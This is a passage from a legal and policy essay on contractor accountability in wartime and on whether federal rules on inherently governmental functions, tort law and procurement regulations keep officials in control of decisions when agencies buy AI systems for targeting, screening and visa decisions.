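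The State Department also found it hard to do without the company. It renewed Blackwater's contract in April 2008, seven months after the killings. Around that time, Patrick Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, said diplomats could not work in Iraq without private guards. The department changed course only when Iraq forced it to by refusing to license Blackwater in 2009.

Congress created the Commission on Wartime Contracting in 2008 to study contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan. In its final report, *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011), the commission counted more than 260,000 contractor employees there in 2010. Contractors at times outnumbered American troops. Most did support work such as cooking and driving. The commission acknowledged that contractors had performed vital and dangerous tasks, but it estimated that waste and fraud had consumed $31 billion to $60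 billion (15% to 29%) of the roughly $206 billion spent on contracts and grants.

These figures measure lost money, not how often companies made decisions that belonged to officials. The commission's criticism of the rule on inherently governmental functions is more useful here. The commission found the rule a poor guide in war because work that the law allows a contractor to do may still be too risky to hand over, and it wanted agencies to consider that risk separately.

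The record shows that contracts made it harder to know who was in charge and which court could act, but neither scandal shows that contractors behave worse than soldiers. Soldiers carried out much of the abuse at Abu Ghraib, and Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians at Haditha in 2005. None of those Marines went to prison for the killings.

### Reforms after the scandals

Besides extending the jurisdiction statute, Congress in 2006 allowed courts-martial to try civilians who accompany the armed forces in operations short of declared war. The military tried an Iraqi-Canadian interpreter under this law in 2008 but has rarely used the power, and the constitutional objections from 1957 remain unresolved for trials of American citizens. From 2010 onward, members of Congress introduced bills to cover all federal contractors abroad, whether or not their work supports a military mission, but none passed.

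After Nisour Square, the State Department sent its own agents with Blackwater's convoys and installed video cameras in the vehicles. Congress required the Pentagon to write rules on how armed contractors in combat areas must train and report incidents. A new security agreement ended contractors' immunity from Iraqi law in January 2009. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy later added combat to its examples of work reserved for government employees.

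Congress responded to Abu Ghraib most directly in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2010, which bars contractors from interrogating prisoners in the Defense Department's custody. Contractors may still serve as interpreters, analysts' assistants or technicians if qualified government personnel oversee them. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban for up to 60 days when national security requires it. The law is a better model for AI than a general ban on contracting, because it reserves a specific act for officials while still letting companies assist.

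Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work on the Montreux Document, which seventeen countries, including the United States and Iraq, endorsed in 2008. It restates existing international law on private military companies and recommends good practices, but it creates no new legal duties and no enforcement body. Under the law it restates, a government that hires a company keeps its own obligations and may not contract out a task that the law of war assigns to a state official, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. The document also recommends that governments consider, before hiring a company for a service, whether the work could draw the company's staff into the fighting.

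All these reforms deal with people who carry weapons or question prisoners, so they would hardly affect a software company that never sends anyone to a war zone. The law on lawsuits, however, already covers companies that sell equipment.

### When victims can sue a contractor

People harmed in a war usually cannot recover damages from the American government. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many injuries its employees cause, but not for decisions that involve policy discretion. The act's combatant activities exception also bars claims that arise from the military's combat activities in wartime.

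Those exceptions do not cover contractors. A victim can therefore sue the company, usually under state law, and the company will often reply with pre-emption, the argument that federal law blocks the claim. The Supreme Court accepted a limited form of this argument in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The government had required that design. Since nobody could sue the government for choosing it, the Court thought that state law should not punish the company for building it. The manufacturer of military equipment escapes liability for a design defect if:

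1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A company that sells the government a stock model generally gets no protection, because the government did not choose the feature that caused the harm. The same applies if the specifications do not cover that feature. In the Court's example, the government specifies only how much an air conditioner must cool, so the manufacturer can meet both the contract and a state's safety rules.

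Some appeals courts then went much further and held that in wartime nobody could bring a state-law claim against a contractor whose work was part of combat activities under military command. The Fourth Circuit applied this rule even to a contractor accused of violating the military's instructions.

The Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor provided logistics at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where military policy required it to hire Afghans whenever possible. The military screened Ahmad Nayeb, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. Base rules required Fluor to escort him and keep him in constant view whenever he left his work site. According to the Army's investigation, Fluor let him borrow tools he did not need, which he used to build a bomb. On Veterans Day in 2016, he moved around the base undetected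 for nearly an hour. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him, Nayeb set off the bomb. The explosion killed five people and left Hencely permanently disabled.

Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a contractor has a defense when the government told it to do what it is being sued for. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Even for combat activities, the majority would block a claim only if the challenged act can reasonably count as the military's own conduct or decision and state law conflicts with that decision. The Court did not decide whether Fluor was negligent, and sent the case back so that Hencely could try to prove that it was.

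Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, would have blocked the suit because the Constitution gives only the federal government the power to wage war. He expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the Army for admitting a former Taliban member, which would leave a jury to judge military policy. Commanders might have to testify, the parties might demand secret documents, and the trial court might have to apply Afghan law. Alito also feared that contractors would have to weigh battlefield needs against what a jury might think years later.

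The majority is more convincing on the constitutional point, since American courts have heard claims about wartime conduct since at least 1804. But Alito's practical worries would be more serious in a case about AI. A family trying to prove that a model misidentified their house would need the images, the model's output and the reasons for the strike, and most of this would be secret. The government can refuse to disclose such evidence by invoking the state secrets privilege, which sometimes ends a case. The right to sue may therefore help a strike victim's family much less than it helps an injured soldier when the Army has published a report blaming the contractor.

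Congress could also overrule *Hencely* and restore the wider protection, or limit protection to contractors who followed specific commands, according to an August 2026 Congressional Research Service analysis of the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defense companies were expected to reconsider their risks and prices.

### The Abu Ghraib verdict

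The Abu Ghraib prisoners relied on a different law, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over violations of the law of nations. In 2004 the Supreme Court had left open a narrow set of claims under the statute for modern human rights abuses, if the international rule was specific and widely accepted. Suhail Al Shimari, a school principal, sued CACI in 2008 with several others, including a fruit vendor and a journalist. They began with claims under both the statute and state law, but later dropped the state claims.

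A first trial in April 2024 ended without a verdict. That November, a second jury found that CACI had conspired both to torture prisoners and to treat them in cruel, inhuman and degrading ways. It awarded each of the three remaining plaintiffs $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors*, theirs was the only lawsuit by Abu Ghraib torture victims to reach trial. A court had dismissed another in 2009, and a third had ended in a settlement in 2012.

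The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict against CACI on March 12, 2026, by two votes to one. CACI had argued that it shared the government's immunity. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) explains that this argument failed because CACI never claimed that the government had authorized the specific acts. The Supreme Court took a similar view of Fluor's conduct six weeks later.

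The verdict lasted only until the summer. On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, in which members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that began in China, said that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, held that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. At most, the statute still supports claims like the three recognized in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. The Court also held that victims cannot use the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 to sue people who only helped a torturer.

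On August 28, the Fourth Circuit withdrew its earlier opinion and ordered the Abu Ghraib case dismissed. The plaintiffs had argued that CACI's conduct corresponded to piracy, but the court saw no way for their claims to proceed after *Cisco*. It did not find that the jury had been wrong about the facts.

The dismissal is "without prejudice", so the plaintiffs could in principle sue again on other grounds. *Hencely* has made state-law claims against military contractors much stronger than they were when these plaintiffs dropped theirs. But the abuse took place in 2003, and the time limits have probably expired. The Falun Gong plaintiffs are still pursuing state-law claims against Cisco, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026).

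*Cisco* makes it harder for foreigners harmed by American AI to sue the vendor. CACI (2026) described the verdict against it as liability for employees who had allegedly conspired with the soldiers who committed torture. An AI vendor would usually be at least as far removed from the harm, since an official would stand between its model and the victim. Even before June, a foreign victim would have struggled to show that the vendor had conspired with anyone. Now the victim will generally need a claim under state or foreign law.

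### Three hypothetical AI vendors

No court is known to have applied *Hencely* to an AI vendor, so the answers below are inferences. The first two stay close to what the Supreme Court has decided, while the third is much less certain.

Suppose a contract requires a targeting system to block any proposed strike within 200 meters of a listed hospital. The vendor releases an update that disables the check, and an officer relying on the system approves a strike that kills patients. The system no longer conforms to its specification, so the defense from *Boyle* fails. Nobody in government authorized the change, which also weighs against the vendor under *Hencely*. Federal law would probably not block a negligence claim just because the vendor was working for the military. This is the easiest of the three cases because the vendor's position is much like Fluor's.

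Suppose an agency orders a name-matching system for travelers and specifies in writing how similar two names must be to count as a match. The vendor warns that the setting will flag many innocent people, but the agency insists. Border officers then detain an innocent man for two days. *Boyle* would protect the vendor if courts treat software like other equipment, which is likely but not settled, and if they extend the case beyond military equipment, as some lower courts have done. The government might well be immune too, because officials used their discretion when they chose the setting. The man might recover nothing, even though it is clear that the agency made the decision.

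That outcome is hard on him, but it leaves the value judgment with officials, where the law is meant to keep it. It also gives vendors a reason to ask for precise instructions and to put their warnings in writing. A vendor would lose the protection if it knew of a danger and hid it from an agency that did not know.

A government signature on a vendor's own design may not protect the vendor from a lawsuit. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about the deaths of Navy divers, the Fifth Circuit held that the government does not exercise discretion over a design if it merely rubber-stamps the contractor's choices. This is stricter than the constitutional rule on private delegation, under which an agency's approval counts even if the agency gives it freely. A vendor that wrote every setting itself and got quick approval could therefore satisfy the Constitution and still have to defend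 a lawsuit.

In the third case, an agency buys a model to find weapons in drone video. The contract requires 95% accuracy on a test, and the model passes. In use, it labels a farmer's tool as a rifle, and an officer orders an attack. Nobody specified this behavior. The contract resembles the one for the air conditioner, because the government specified a level of performance but not how to achieve it. By that reasoning, federal law would not block the claim.

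The vendor could reply that by accepting 95% accuracy, the agency also accepted a 5% error rate. This seems weak, because accepting an error rate is not the same as choosing a particular flaw, though it would be stronger if the agency had known that the model confused tools with rifles. The vendor could also argue that the attack was the military's own decision because the officer ordered it. That argument is much better if the officer studied the video independently. If the officer had five seconds and no other information, a court might disregard the approval and focus on the model, but *Hencely* does not specify how much judgment an official must exercise.

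Even if the claim survived, the family would have to prove that the vendor was careless. A carefully built and tested model still makes mistakes, and if this was one of them, the vendor might owe nothing. With the government immune and the officer protected, that would leave a responsibility gap in law as well as in ethics.

An older case shows another obstacle to suing over an attack. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a Navy cruiser with the computerized Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a warplane and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and companies involved in making Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected the claims against both, partly because it held that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force in wartime. Hencely was an American soldier injured by an enemy, so his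 case did not test that principle. A court could still use it against the families in the hospital and drone examples.

Congress has also protected some security vendors by statute. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits a company's liability for claims arising from a terrorist attack if the Department of Homeland Security has approved its antiterrorism product. The law could protect the maker of a screening tool that failed to flag an attacker, but it would probably not help if the tool flagged an innocent traveler and there was no attack.

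### Where the comparison with armed guards fails

Criminal law produced the only convictions over Nisour Square, but it would do much less against an AI vendor. It is built to judge choices like a guard's decision to shoot, and a jury could ask what each Blackwater guard saw and intended. An engineer who set a threshold a year earlier in California would usually have intended no harm to anyone. The engineer's location would make jurisdiction simpler, but prosecutors would rarely have a crime to charge.

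Evidence is also harder to find when a model is involved. Iraqi police and other guards saw the shootings and could testify about them. A traveler whom a model ranks as dangerous may never learn that a model was involved, and the officer who stops that traveler may not know why the score was high. An agency may also run the same faulty model at every airport in the country, whereas Raven 23 could endanger only the people around its convoy.

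In other ways software is easier to control than a guard. An agency can test a model on thousands of past cases before using it, keep a record of every output, and withdraw a bad update everywhere on the same day. Nobody could have tested how Raven 23 would behave under stress in a crowded square. These advantages depend on the agency having the access and skill to use them.

A shortage of in-house expertise is the contracting problem that applies most directly to AI. The military hired CACI because it was short of interrogators, so it also had few people who could tell whether CACI's interrogators were doing the job properly. An agency that buys AI because it has no AI engineers will have the same trouble supervising the vendor.

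## Does the rule apply when an agency buys AI?

The rule on inherently governmental functions covers some ways of obtaining AI much more clearly than others. It plainly covers a vendor's engineers who work for an agency under an ordinary service contract. The regulation that contracting officers use probably does not cover a simple software license, and it does not cover other transaction agreements, the flexible deals behind the Pentagon's best-known AI awards of 2025. An official should therefore find out what the agency is buying, and under what kind of agreement, before judging whether a decision may be handed over.

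The table gives the likely answers for five common arrangements. No court seems to have ruled on any of them, so the answers are inferences from the text of subpart 7.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

| What the agency obtains | Does subpart 7.5 apply? | What the official should check |
|---|---|---|
| A license to run software on the agency's own computers | Probably not | Settings that contain a value judgment |
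| Ongoing access to a model on the vendor's computers | Unclear | Updates that change the results |
| A prototype under an other transaction agreement | No | Advice and staff that come with the prototype |
| A model inside another company's platform | Depends on the platform contract | Whether the agency can get answers from the model's maker |
| Vendor engineers working inside the agency | Yes, under a FAR contract for services | What the engineers actually do each day |

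### Products and services

Subpart 7.5 covers "all contracts for services", with a few exceptions such as advisory committees. The FAR has long defined a service contract as one that directly engages a contractor's time and effort to perform a task rather than supply an item. If an agency licenses a name-matching program and its own staff install and run it, the vendor has supplied an item.

Access to a model over the internet is harder to classify. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, where officials said they buy AI as a service when the vendor provides capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis. But the report describes how agencies buy AI, not how the FAR classifies the purchase. A vendor's computers may answer thousands of an agency's questions without any vendor employee spending time on them,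 so the agency could argue that it had not bought a service under the traditional definition.

A definition proposed in June 2026 would fit such subscriptions a little better. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) explains that a service contract would be one whose primary purpose is "obtaining services". It would still be unclear whether an automated answer is a service, and mixed purchases would remain a problem. If an agency pays $10 million for a license and $500,000 for engineers to configure it, the primary purpose is arguably the license, even though the engineers may make the choices that matter most. A careful official would buy the engineering separately, or at least review it as if it were a separate contract.

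Agencies that buy products are still partly bound by the rule. Another part of the FAR makes agency heads responsible for ensuring that no contract results in a contractor performing an inherently governmental function, and that officials keep effective control over how contractors carry out their contracts and orders. This duty is not limited to services, and Schwabe's comparison shows that the 2025 overhaul kept it. An agency therefore could not have a company's staff select targets under a software license. But the duty concerns what a contractor performs, so it does not settle whether a company performs anything when its model runs on a government computer.

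GAO also found that companies sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. Nobody may then have decided which function the tool will serve. This is more likely with a general-purpose model, because an agency can buy it to draft memos and staff can later use it to rank suspects without a new purchase.

### The written determination

For contracts that subpart 7.5 covers, the main safeguard is the written determination under section 7.503(e) that none of the work is inherently governmental. The responsible official must provide this determination with the statement of work, and again with any modification of that statement. The agency must resolve disagreements about the determination before asking for bids.

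Agencies can add their own steps. At the Commerce Department, a contracting officer who sees a substantial question must refer it to the department's procurement lawyers. The head of the contracting office resolves any disagreement after consulting them, according to the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile (2010).

The Department of War, the Defense Department's new name, has more detailed requirements in its *Class Deviation*, which took effect on February 1, 2026. Its officials must prepare the determination using DoD Instruction 1100.22, the department's guide to dividing work among service members, civilian employees and contractors. They must also confirm that the instruction does not exempt any of the work from private performance. The instruction dates from 2010, and a model does not fit naturally into any of its three groups. An official can use it to classify a vendor engineer's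 job. To apply it to a model, the official would have to ask whose work the model is taking over and whether a contractor could have done that work.

The deviation's guidance on crises is more useful for AI. If contracted work would become inherently governmental in a crisis, the contract must provide for removing that work when a specified event occurs or the contracting officer gives notice. Planners must also consider whether the contractor should train service members to take over. An engineer's changes to a video-analysis tool's settings might be ordinary technical work during an exercise but could affect which buildings the military attacks during a bombing campaign. The contract could name the start of hostilities as the event that transfers control of those settings to military personnel.

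An official must renew the determination when the statement of work changes, but a vendor can retrain its model without changing that statement. The new version might rank people quite differently, and section 7.503(e) would not require a new review. Agencies could close this gap by treating any update that changes results in a sensitive function as a modification.

### The 2025 overhaul and the 2026 proposal

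Officials need to check which version of the FAR binds them. The permanent text is in the Code of Federal Regulations. In 2025 the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the regulation, issued replacement text for agencies to adopt as temporary deviations, and Wiley reports that nearly all agencies did. Under the Pentagon's deviation, its contracting officers must use the replacement text of Part 7 "in lieu of" the permanent text. On June 23, 2026, the Council proposed new permanent text.

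The 2025 version keeps the ban, the list of examples and the written determination, all in subpart 7.5. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) would move the policy to a new subpart 37.3, within the part on service contracts. The Council reasoned that deciding which functions must stay governmental is especially critical to planning service contracts. This is sensible for contracts that supply people, but an official buying a software license for AI would have little reason to open the part on services.

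The proposal keeps the ban and the 20 examples. It would also add duties to the regulation, similar to those in the 2011 policy letter, on overseeing contractors, having them identify themselves and labeling their documents. The labeling duty suits human contractors better than models. A threat assessment written by a vendor's analyst would need a label, but if a government employee typed a question and the vendor's model wrote the same assessment, the employee might reasonably regard the document as the agency's own.

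The Council did not say it was ending the written determination when it explained the move to Part 37, and it described its changes to that part as not substantive. An official should still confirm that the determination survives in any final rule. Wiley reported in June that final rules were widely expected to take effect in 2026, but the Council had given no date. The Pentagon's deviation stays in force until the department rescinds it or the regulations incorporate it. Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026) treats the 2025 deviations as an interim framework.

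Two other proposals could matter more for AI than the relocation does. According to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, contracting officers would have to look first for commercial products and services on existing government-wide contracts, then for other commercial products and services, and only then for custom work. This would probably save time and money. It would also steer agencies toward standard AI products, whose design they have not specified. The rule on inherently governmental functions is least clear for these products.

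The second proposal is a sunset rule. Any FAR section not required by statute would expire after four years unless the Council renewed it, though an expired section would stay in the regulation until the Council removed it through rulemaking. The FAIR Act does not itself require a written determination before each contract, so the determination could come up for review every few years. Agencies that find it burdensome could then ask the Council to drop it.

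### The Pentagon's July 2025 awards

An other transaction agreement is a binding agreement that Congress lets certain agencies make outside the FAR. The Pentagon often uses these agreements for prototypes, partly to attract technology companies that would not accept ordinary procurement rules. A successful prototype can lead to a production agreement without a new competition if the original award was competitive. GAO found that some agencies had used agreements outside the FAR to develop more advanced AI.

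In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's as a prototype other transaction agreement, and Anthropic described its own the same way. Google's and xAI's are probably the same type, since all four share much of their language.

Subpart 7.5 therefore did not require a written determination for these awards. OMB's Circular A-76 still directs agencies to perform inherently governmental activities with government personnel, and the constitutional limits on private power apply whatever the type of agreement. In practice, though, having to write the determination makes somebody consider whether the work is inherently governmental before signing. The Pentagon could voluntarily prepare one for an other transaction agreement, and doing so for a prototype meant to support military decisions would take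 a modest amount of extra work.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. As part of the prototype work, the companies agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting AI, take part in simulated scenarios with its staff and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats, as well as test data for military uses.

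Most of this advice would probably be permissible even under the FAR. The FAR reserves determining agency policy for the government, but preparing strategy options for officials is closely associated work. The question would be whether Pentagon staff knew enough about AI to reject the companies' suggestions. The companies would also sell more if the strategy adopted more AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. That seems right, although the companies know things about their models that nobody else does. The Pentagon would do best to hear their forecasts and have someone else check them.

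The FAR also restricts contracts for advice. Under the FAR Council's proposed text, agencies must not use these contracts for decision-making work that is the direct responsibility of agency officials. The proposal doesn't count routine information technology services as advice unless they are an integral part of a contract for advice. Whether the restriction covers a company that sells a model together with strategic advice could therefore depend on how the agency writes the contract.

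### Engineers inside military commands

The clearest case for applying the rule arose in February 2026, when OpenAI and the Pentagon, during a dispute over what limits AI companies may place on military use, amended their agreement to cover classified networks. Under the amendment, OpenAI embeds engineers with the military to help government employees deploy its system. The engineers may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in each region, and at the commands below them.

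Under an ordinary service contract, an official would have had to certify that these engineers would do no inherently governmental work. Helping an officer log in or fix a broken data feed would easily meet that requirement. Deciding which intelligence reports the system may search is more doubtful, because that choice affects what a commander sees. If an engineer wrote the instructions a model used to rank possible targets, and no officer reviewed them, the engineer would be setting military priorities. The published terms do not show which of these tasks OpenAI's engineers perform.

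The amendment has a "System Oversight" section, but the government redacted all of it. The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section. Its absence is weak evidence that those companies' systems get less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks.

If officers direct a vendor's engineers much as they direct their own staff, the arrangement begins to look like a personal services contract, which the FAR generally allows only when a statute authorizes it. Subpart 7.5 does not apply to personal services contracts authorized by statute, presumably because the government directly controls the people doing the work. An agency that wants outside engineers to make sensitive choices could use such a contract or hire them temporarily as employees. Officials would direct the engineers under both options, and hiring them would also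 subject them to the ethics rules for federal staff.

### Models on another company's platform

An agency may also use a model without an agreement with the company that made it. In November 2024, for example, Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced that American defense and intelligence agencies could use Anthropic's models through Palantir's platform. In an arrangement like this, the agency's contract is with the platform company, and the model's maker is that company's supplier.

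If the platform contract is for services, the written determination should cover all the work in it, whichever company does that work. Getting information is harder, because the platform company may not know what data the model's maker used, and the maker may not know which decisions the model supports. An official who wants to know why a new version flags more people may have no contractual right to ask the maker, the only company that could explain it. The agency can fix this only by requiring the platform company to get those answers from the maker. The agency should set that requirement before signing, while it still has bargaining power.

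### OMB's guidance on buying AI

OMB issued a separate memorandum on AI purchases in April 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22). It covers matters such as competition, data rights and dependence on a single vendor. It also encourages agencies to get notice before vendors add new AI features, which would help with unannounced updates. But it does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, commanding forces and operating weapons. It could help a civilian agency that buys a tool for inspecting cargo, but it would not govern most purchases of AI for military targeting.

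Agencies have been slow to learn from their AI purchases. OMB wants them to share what they know through an online repository. Officials at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration told GAO that they were not prepared to do so, because their policies did not require them to collect lessons. GAO recommended that all four agencies change their policies, and they agreed. A record of how an agency's officials kept or lost control of an AI tool would help the next buyer more than another general statement of principle.

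### Whether a model is only a tool

These arrangements all reflect a disagreement about whether an AI vendor performs a government function at all. On one reading, it does not, because a model is a tool. A Navy missile may contain software that distinguishes a ship from its surroundings, but the captain who fires it performs the government function, not the manufacturer. The FAIR Act's exclusion for advice supports this reading, and so does the text of subpart 7.5, which covers services and bans contractors from performing functions. The reading is also practical, because agencies could hardly buy equipment if every design choice raised a legal question.

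On the other reading, a vendor exercises discretion when it chooses a model's data, thresholds and default settings. Suppose a company sells a system that labels every vehicle in drone video as military or civilian, with no category for uncertain cases. An officer who sees a truck labeled "military" cannot tell whether the model's confidence was high or low. By leaving out that category, the company has decided how to handle uncertain cases, which is a decision for commanders.

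The text also gives this reading some support. The test for the written determination is whether a contract restricts officials' judgment, including in their use of "contractor services or work products". A model's output could well be a work product. The phrase suggests the drafters cared about both who does the work and how a contractor's product affects an official's judgment. However, the determination is required only for contracts the subpart already covers, so the phrase cannot by itself extend the rule to a software license.

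Secrecy strengthens the second reading. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to examine and monitor many of these systems, because they are proprietary. An official must know what a vendor's choice is to adopt it as the government's own, so the official can only accept a choice that the vendor keeps secret.

Without some limit, though, the second reading would cover almost any product. A smoke detector also has a threshold, for example, and no federal official needs to set it. A workable version would apply only to choices that the law leaves to officials, and only when no official had knowingly made or approved them. The military could then lawfully buy the vehicle-labeling system if commanders decided how it should display uncertain cases and the military wrote their decision into the requirements.

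The first reading seems to describe current law better for licenses and most subscriptions. The second is more persuasive when a vendor's engineers keep adjusting a system after the agency starts using it, because they are then clearly performing a service. The second reading also fits better with the policy letter's call for officials to exercise independent judgment.

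## Testing whether officials still make the decision

However an agency obtains an AI system, its officials can gradually stop making decisions that are still formally theirs. The best guide to spotting this is section 5-1 of the 2011 policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP). An official can turn it into three questions about any task that a vendor or a model takes part in:

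1. Is the act an exercise of sovereign power by its nature?
2. Does it involve discretion that commits the government to one course of action among several, without set limits and real oversight?
3. Is the contractor's or model's work so extensive, or so nearly final, that it displaces the official's decision?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, a contractor is not allowed to do the work. The third question is also worth asking about models that federal employees built and run, although the ban does not cover them. An official can usually answer the first two questions from documents, but the third requires measurement.

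### One activity at a time

OFPP advised agencies to analyze individual activities instead of whole functions. Suppose the State Department buys a system that recommends refusing visas on security grounds. The vendor's software gathers records, compares each applicant with them and produces a score. An engineer sets the score above which the system recommends refusal, and a consular officer then refuses or grants the visa. Gathering and comparing records is ordinary support work, unlike refusing a visa. An agency is most likely to misclassify setting the cutoff, because it looks like a technical detail.

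The agency should also check the statutes and the letter's list of reserved work before applying any test. Combat is on that list, so the agency doesn't need a test to decide whether a company may carry out an attack.

### Sovereign acts and discretion

OFPP gave three examples of acts that are governmental by nature: arresting a person, sentencing a convicted person to prison and officially representing the United States in an intergovernmental body. These acts are governmental however much discretion they involve. A contractor who arrested only people named in a judge's warrant would decide almost nothing but would still be performing a governmental act.

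Refusing a visa probably belongs in the same group, since deciding which foreigners may enter is one of the oldest powers of a state. A company therefore could not refuse visas, even under rules so exact that any two clerks would reach the same result. The test is little help with earlier steps, such as comparing two spellings of a name, because they involve no exercise of sovereign power. OFPP accepted that the test's value might be limited. The test works best for the final step in a process, which agencies are the least likely to hand over anyway.

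A contractor's choice fails the discretion test if it commits the government to a course of action when others were available. The exception is when existing rules both set a range of acceptable decisions and put the contractor's choices under meaningful oversight, with an official's final approval whenever necessary.

Suppose the visa scores run from 0 to 100 and the contract asks only for an effective system. If the engineer sets the threshold at 70, with no required range, the engineer has decided how suspicious the government should be. An officer still reviews each recommended refusal, so the threshold doesn't commit the government to refusing applicants who score above 70. But if those who score below 70 get their visas without a further security check, the threshold is the final security decision on them. Officials would still be making the decision if they had studied how many innocent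 and dangerous applicants each threshold would flag, allowed any setting from 75 to 80, and reviewed the engineer's choice before it took effect.

OFPP accepted that contractors use discretion constantly. They may choose their techniques, decide whom to consult and how often to run tests, and even emphasize certain conclusions, as long as they do not decide the overall course of action and an official can override them. This gives AI vendors wide discretion. A vendor could arguably show a high score in red and put the reasons for doubt two clicks away, because that only emphasizes a conclusion.

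Some commenters wanted the test to focus on how much discretion officials keep, but OFPP decided to consider how much contractors exercise as well. For AI, the discretion officials keep is usually the better guide, because even a model with a very narrow task can leave them with nothing to decide. OFPP rejected a proposal to reserve any work where the difficulty of controlling outsiders would create serious risks. It expected such a test to reserve much the same functions and cause confusion. That was reasonable for human contractors, but the test might have been useful for models whose workings officials cannot inspect.

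### When the official's decision is displaced

A contractor can pass both tests and still end up making the decision. The policy letter uses the word "preempt" for this, and OFPP explained it most clearly in a reply to comments about contract prices. OFPP said an official's approval must not be a "rubber stamp", where the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot evaluate the draft or consider alternatives. Like the Fifth Circuit's rule in *Trevino*, this standard requires more of officials than the Constitution does.

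By this standard, a consular officer who sees only a name, a score and the word "refuse" is not making a decision. To make one, the officer would need the records behind the score, enough training to judge them, and a realistic alternative to agreeing, such as calling the applicant in for an interview.

The officer needs time as well. OFPP told agencies to consider whether time constraints, the operational environment or other conditions might limit their ability to manage a contractor or improperly restrict their final approval. If so, it said, using government employees "may be the only way" for officials to keep control. Its example was security in a volatile, dangerous place, where the responsible official cannot predict events and so cannot specify in advance what the guards may do. A model used in a sudden crisis raises the same difficulty, because nobody can have tested it on unforeseen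 events.

That remedy works less well for AI than for guards, because the State Department could replace the vendor's staff with its own employees and still leave the decisions to the model.

### How much five reviewers can check

One way to test whether officials have enough time is to compare the time available for each recommendation with the time a proper check takes. Suppose the visa system recommends 600 refusals a day and five officers each spend eight hours reviewing them. Together they have 2,400 minutes, or four minutes per recommendation. Suppose also that a proper check takes 25 minutes, because the officer has to open the original records, confirm that they concern this applicant, look for an innocent explanation and write down a conclusion.

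Five officers have 2,400 minutes a day between them, enough to properly check 96 applicants at 25 minutes each. The other 504, or 84%, don't get a proper check. If the officers approve the model's recommendations for them anyway, the model is in effect refusing the visas. Even careful, hardworking officers couldn't fix this by dividing their time equally, because four minutes per file is too short for a proper check.

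The table shows what happens when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Proper checks per day | Recommendations without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 504 |
| Each officer has six usable hours, not eight | 72 | 528 |
| Ten officers | 192 | 408 |
| Thirty-two officers | 600 | 0 |
| Volume doubles to 1,200 | 96 | 1,104 |
| Volume falls to 96 | 96 | 0 |
| A proper check takes 15 minutes | 160 | 440 |

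Checking everything would take 250 hours a day, so the department would need 32 officers. An agency that bought the system to save staff is unlikely to hire 27 more people. Reducing the volume by raising the score needed for a recommendation would cost less, but more of the dangerous applicants would then fall below the threshold, and officials would have to decide whether to accept that. Shortening each check is the most attractive option if officers can spend less time finding records in three different databases, but a bad one if they save the time by no longer looking for innocent explanations.

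Triage can help more than the table suggests. Suppose 60 of the 600 recommendations would bar someone permanently, and the other 540 would only delay a visa until an interview. The officers could check all 60 properly in 1,500 minutes. In the remaining 900 minutes, they could properly check 36 of the others, chosen at random, or glance at each of the 540 for 100 seconds. The random checks seem better, because they would at least show how often the system is wrong. An official would then have judged every permanent refusal, though the same five people would be doing the same number of checks.

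This works only if officials choose the sorting rule. If the model sorts cases by its own confidence, it also selects which of its answers a person will examine, and nobody will review the mistakes it is most confident about. The delays also have to be minor in practice. A student who waits two years for an interview may lose a university place.

It also matters what happens to a recommendation before an officer has properly checked it. If it has no effect until then, the model cannot refuse anyone on its own. But 504 applicants would join the queue every day, and managers would soon ask for quicker checks.

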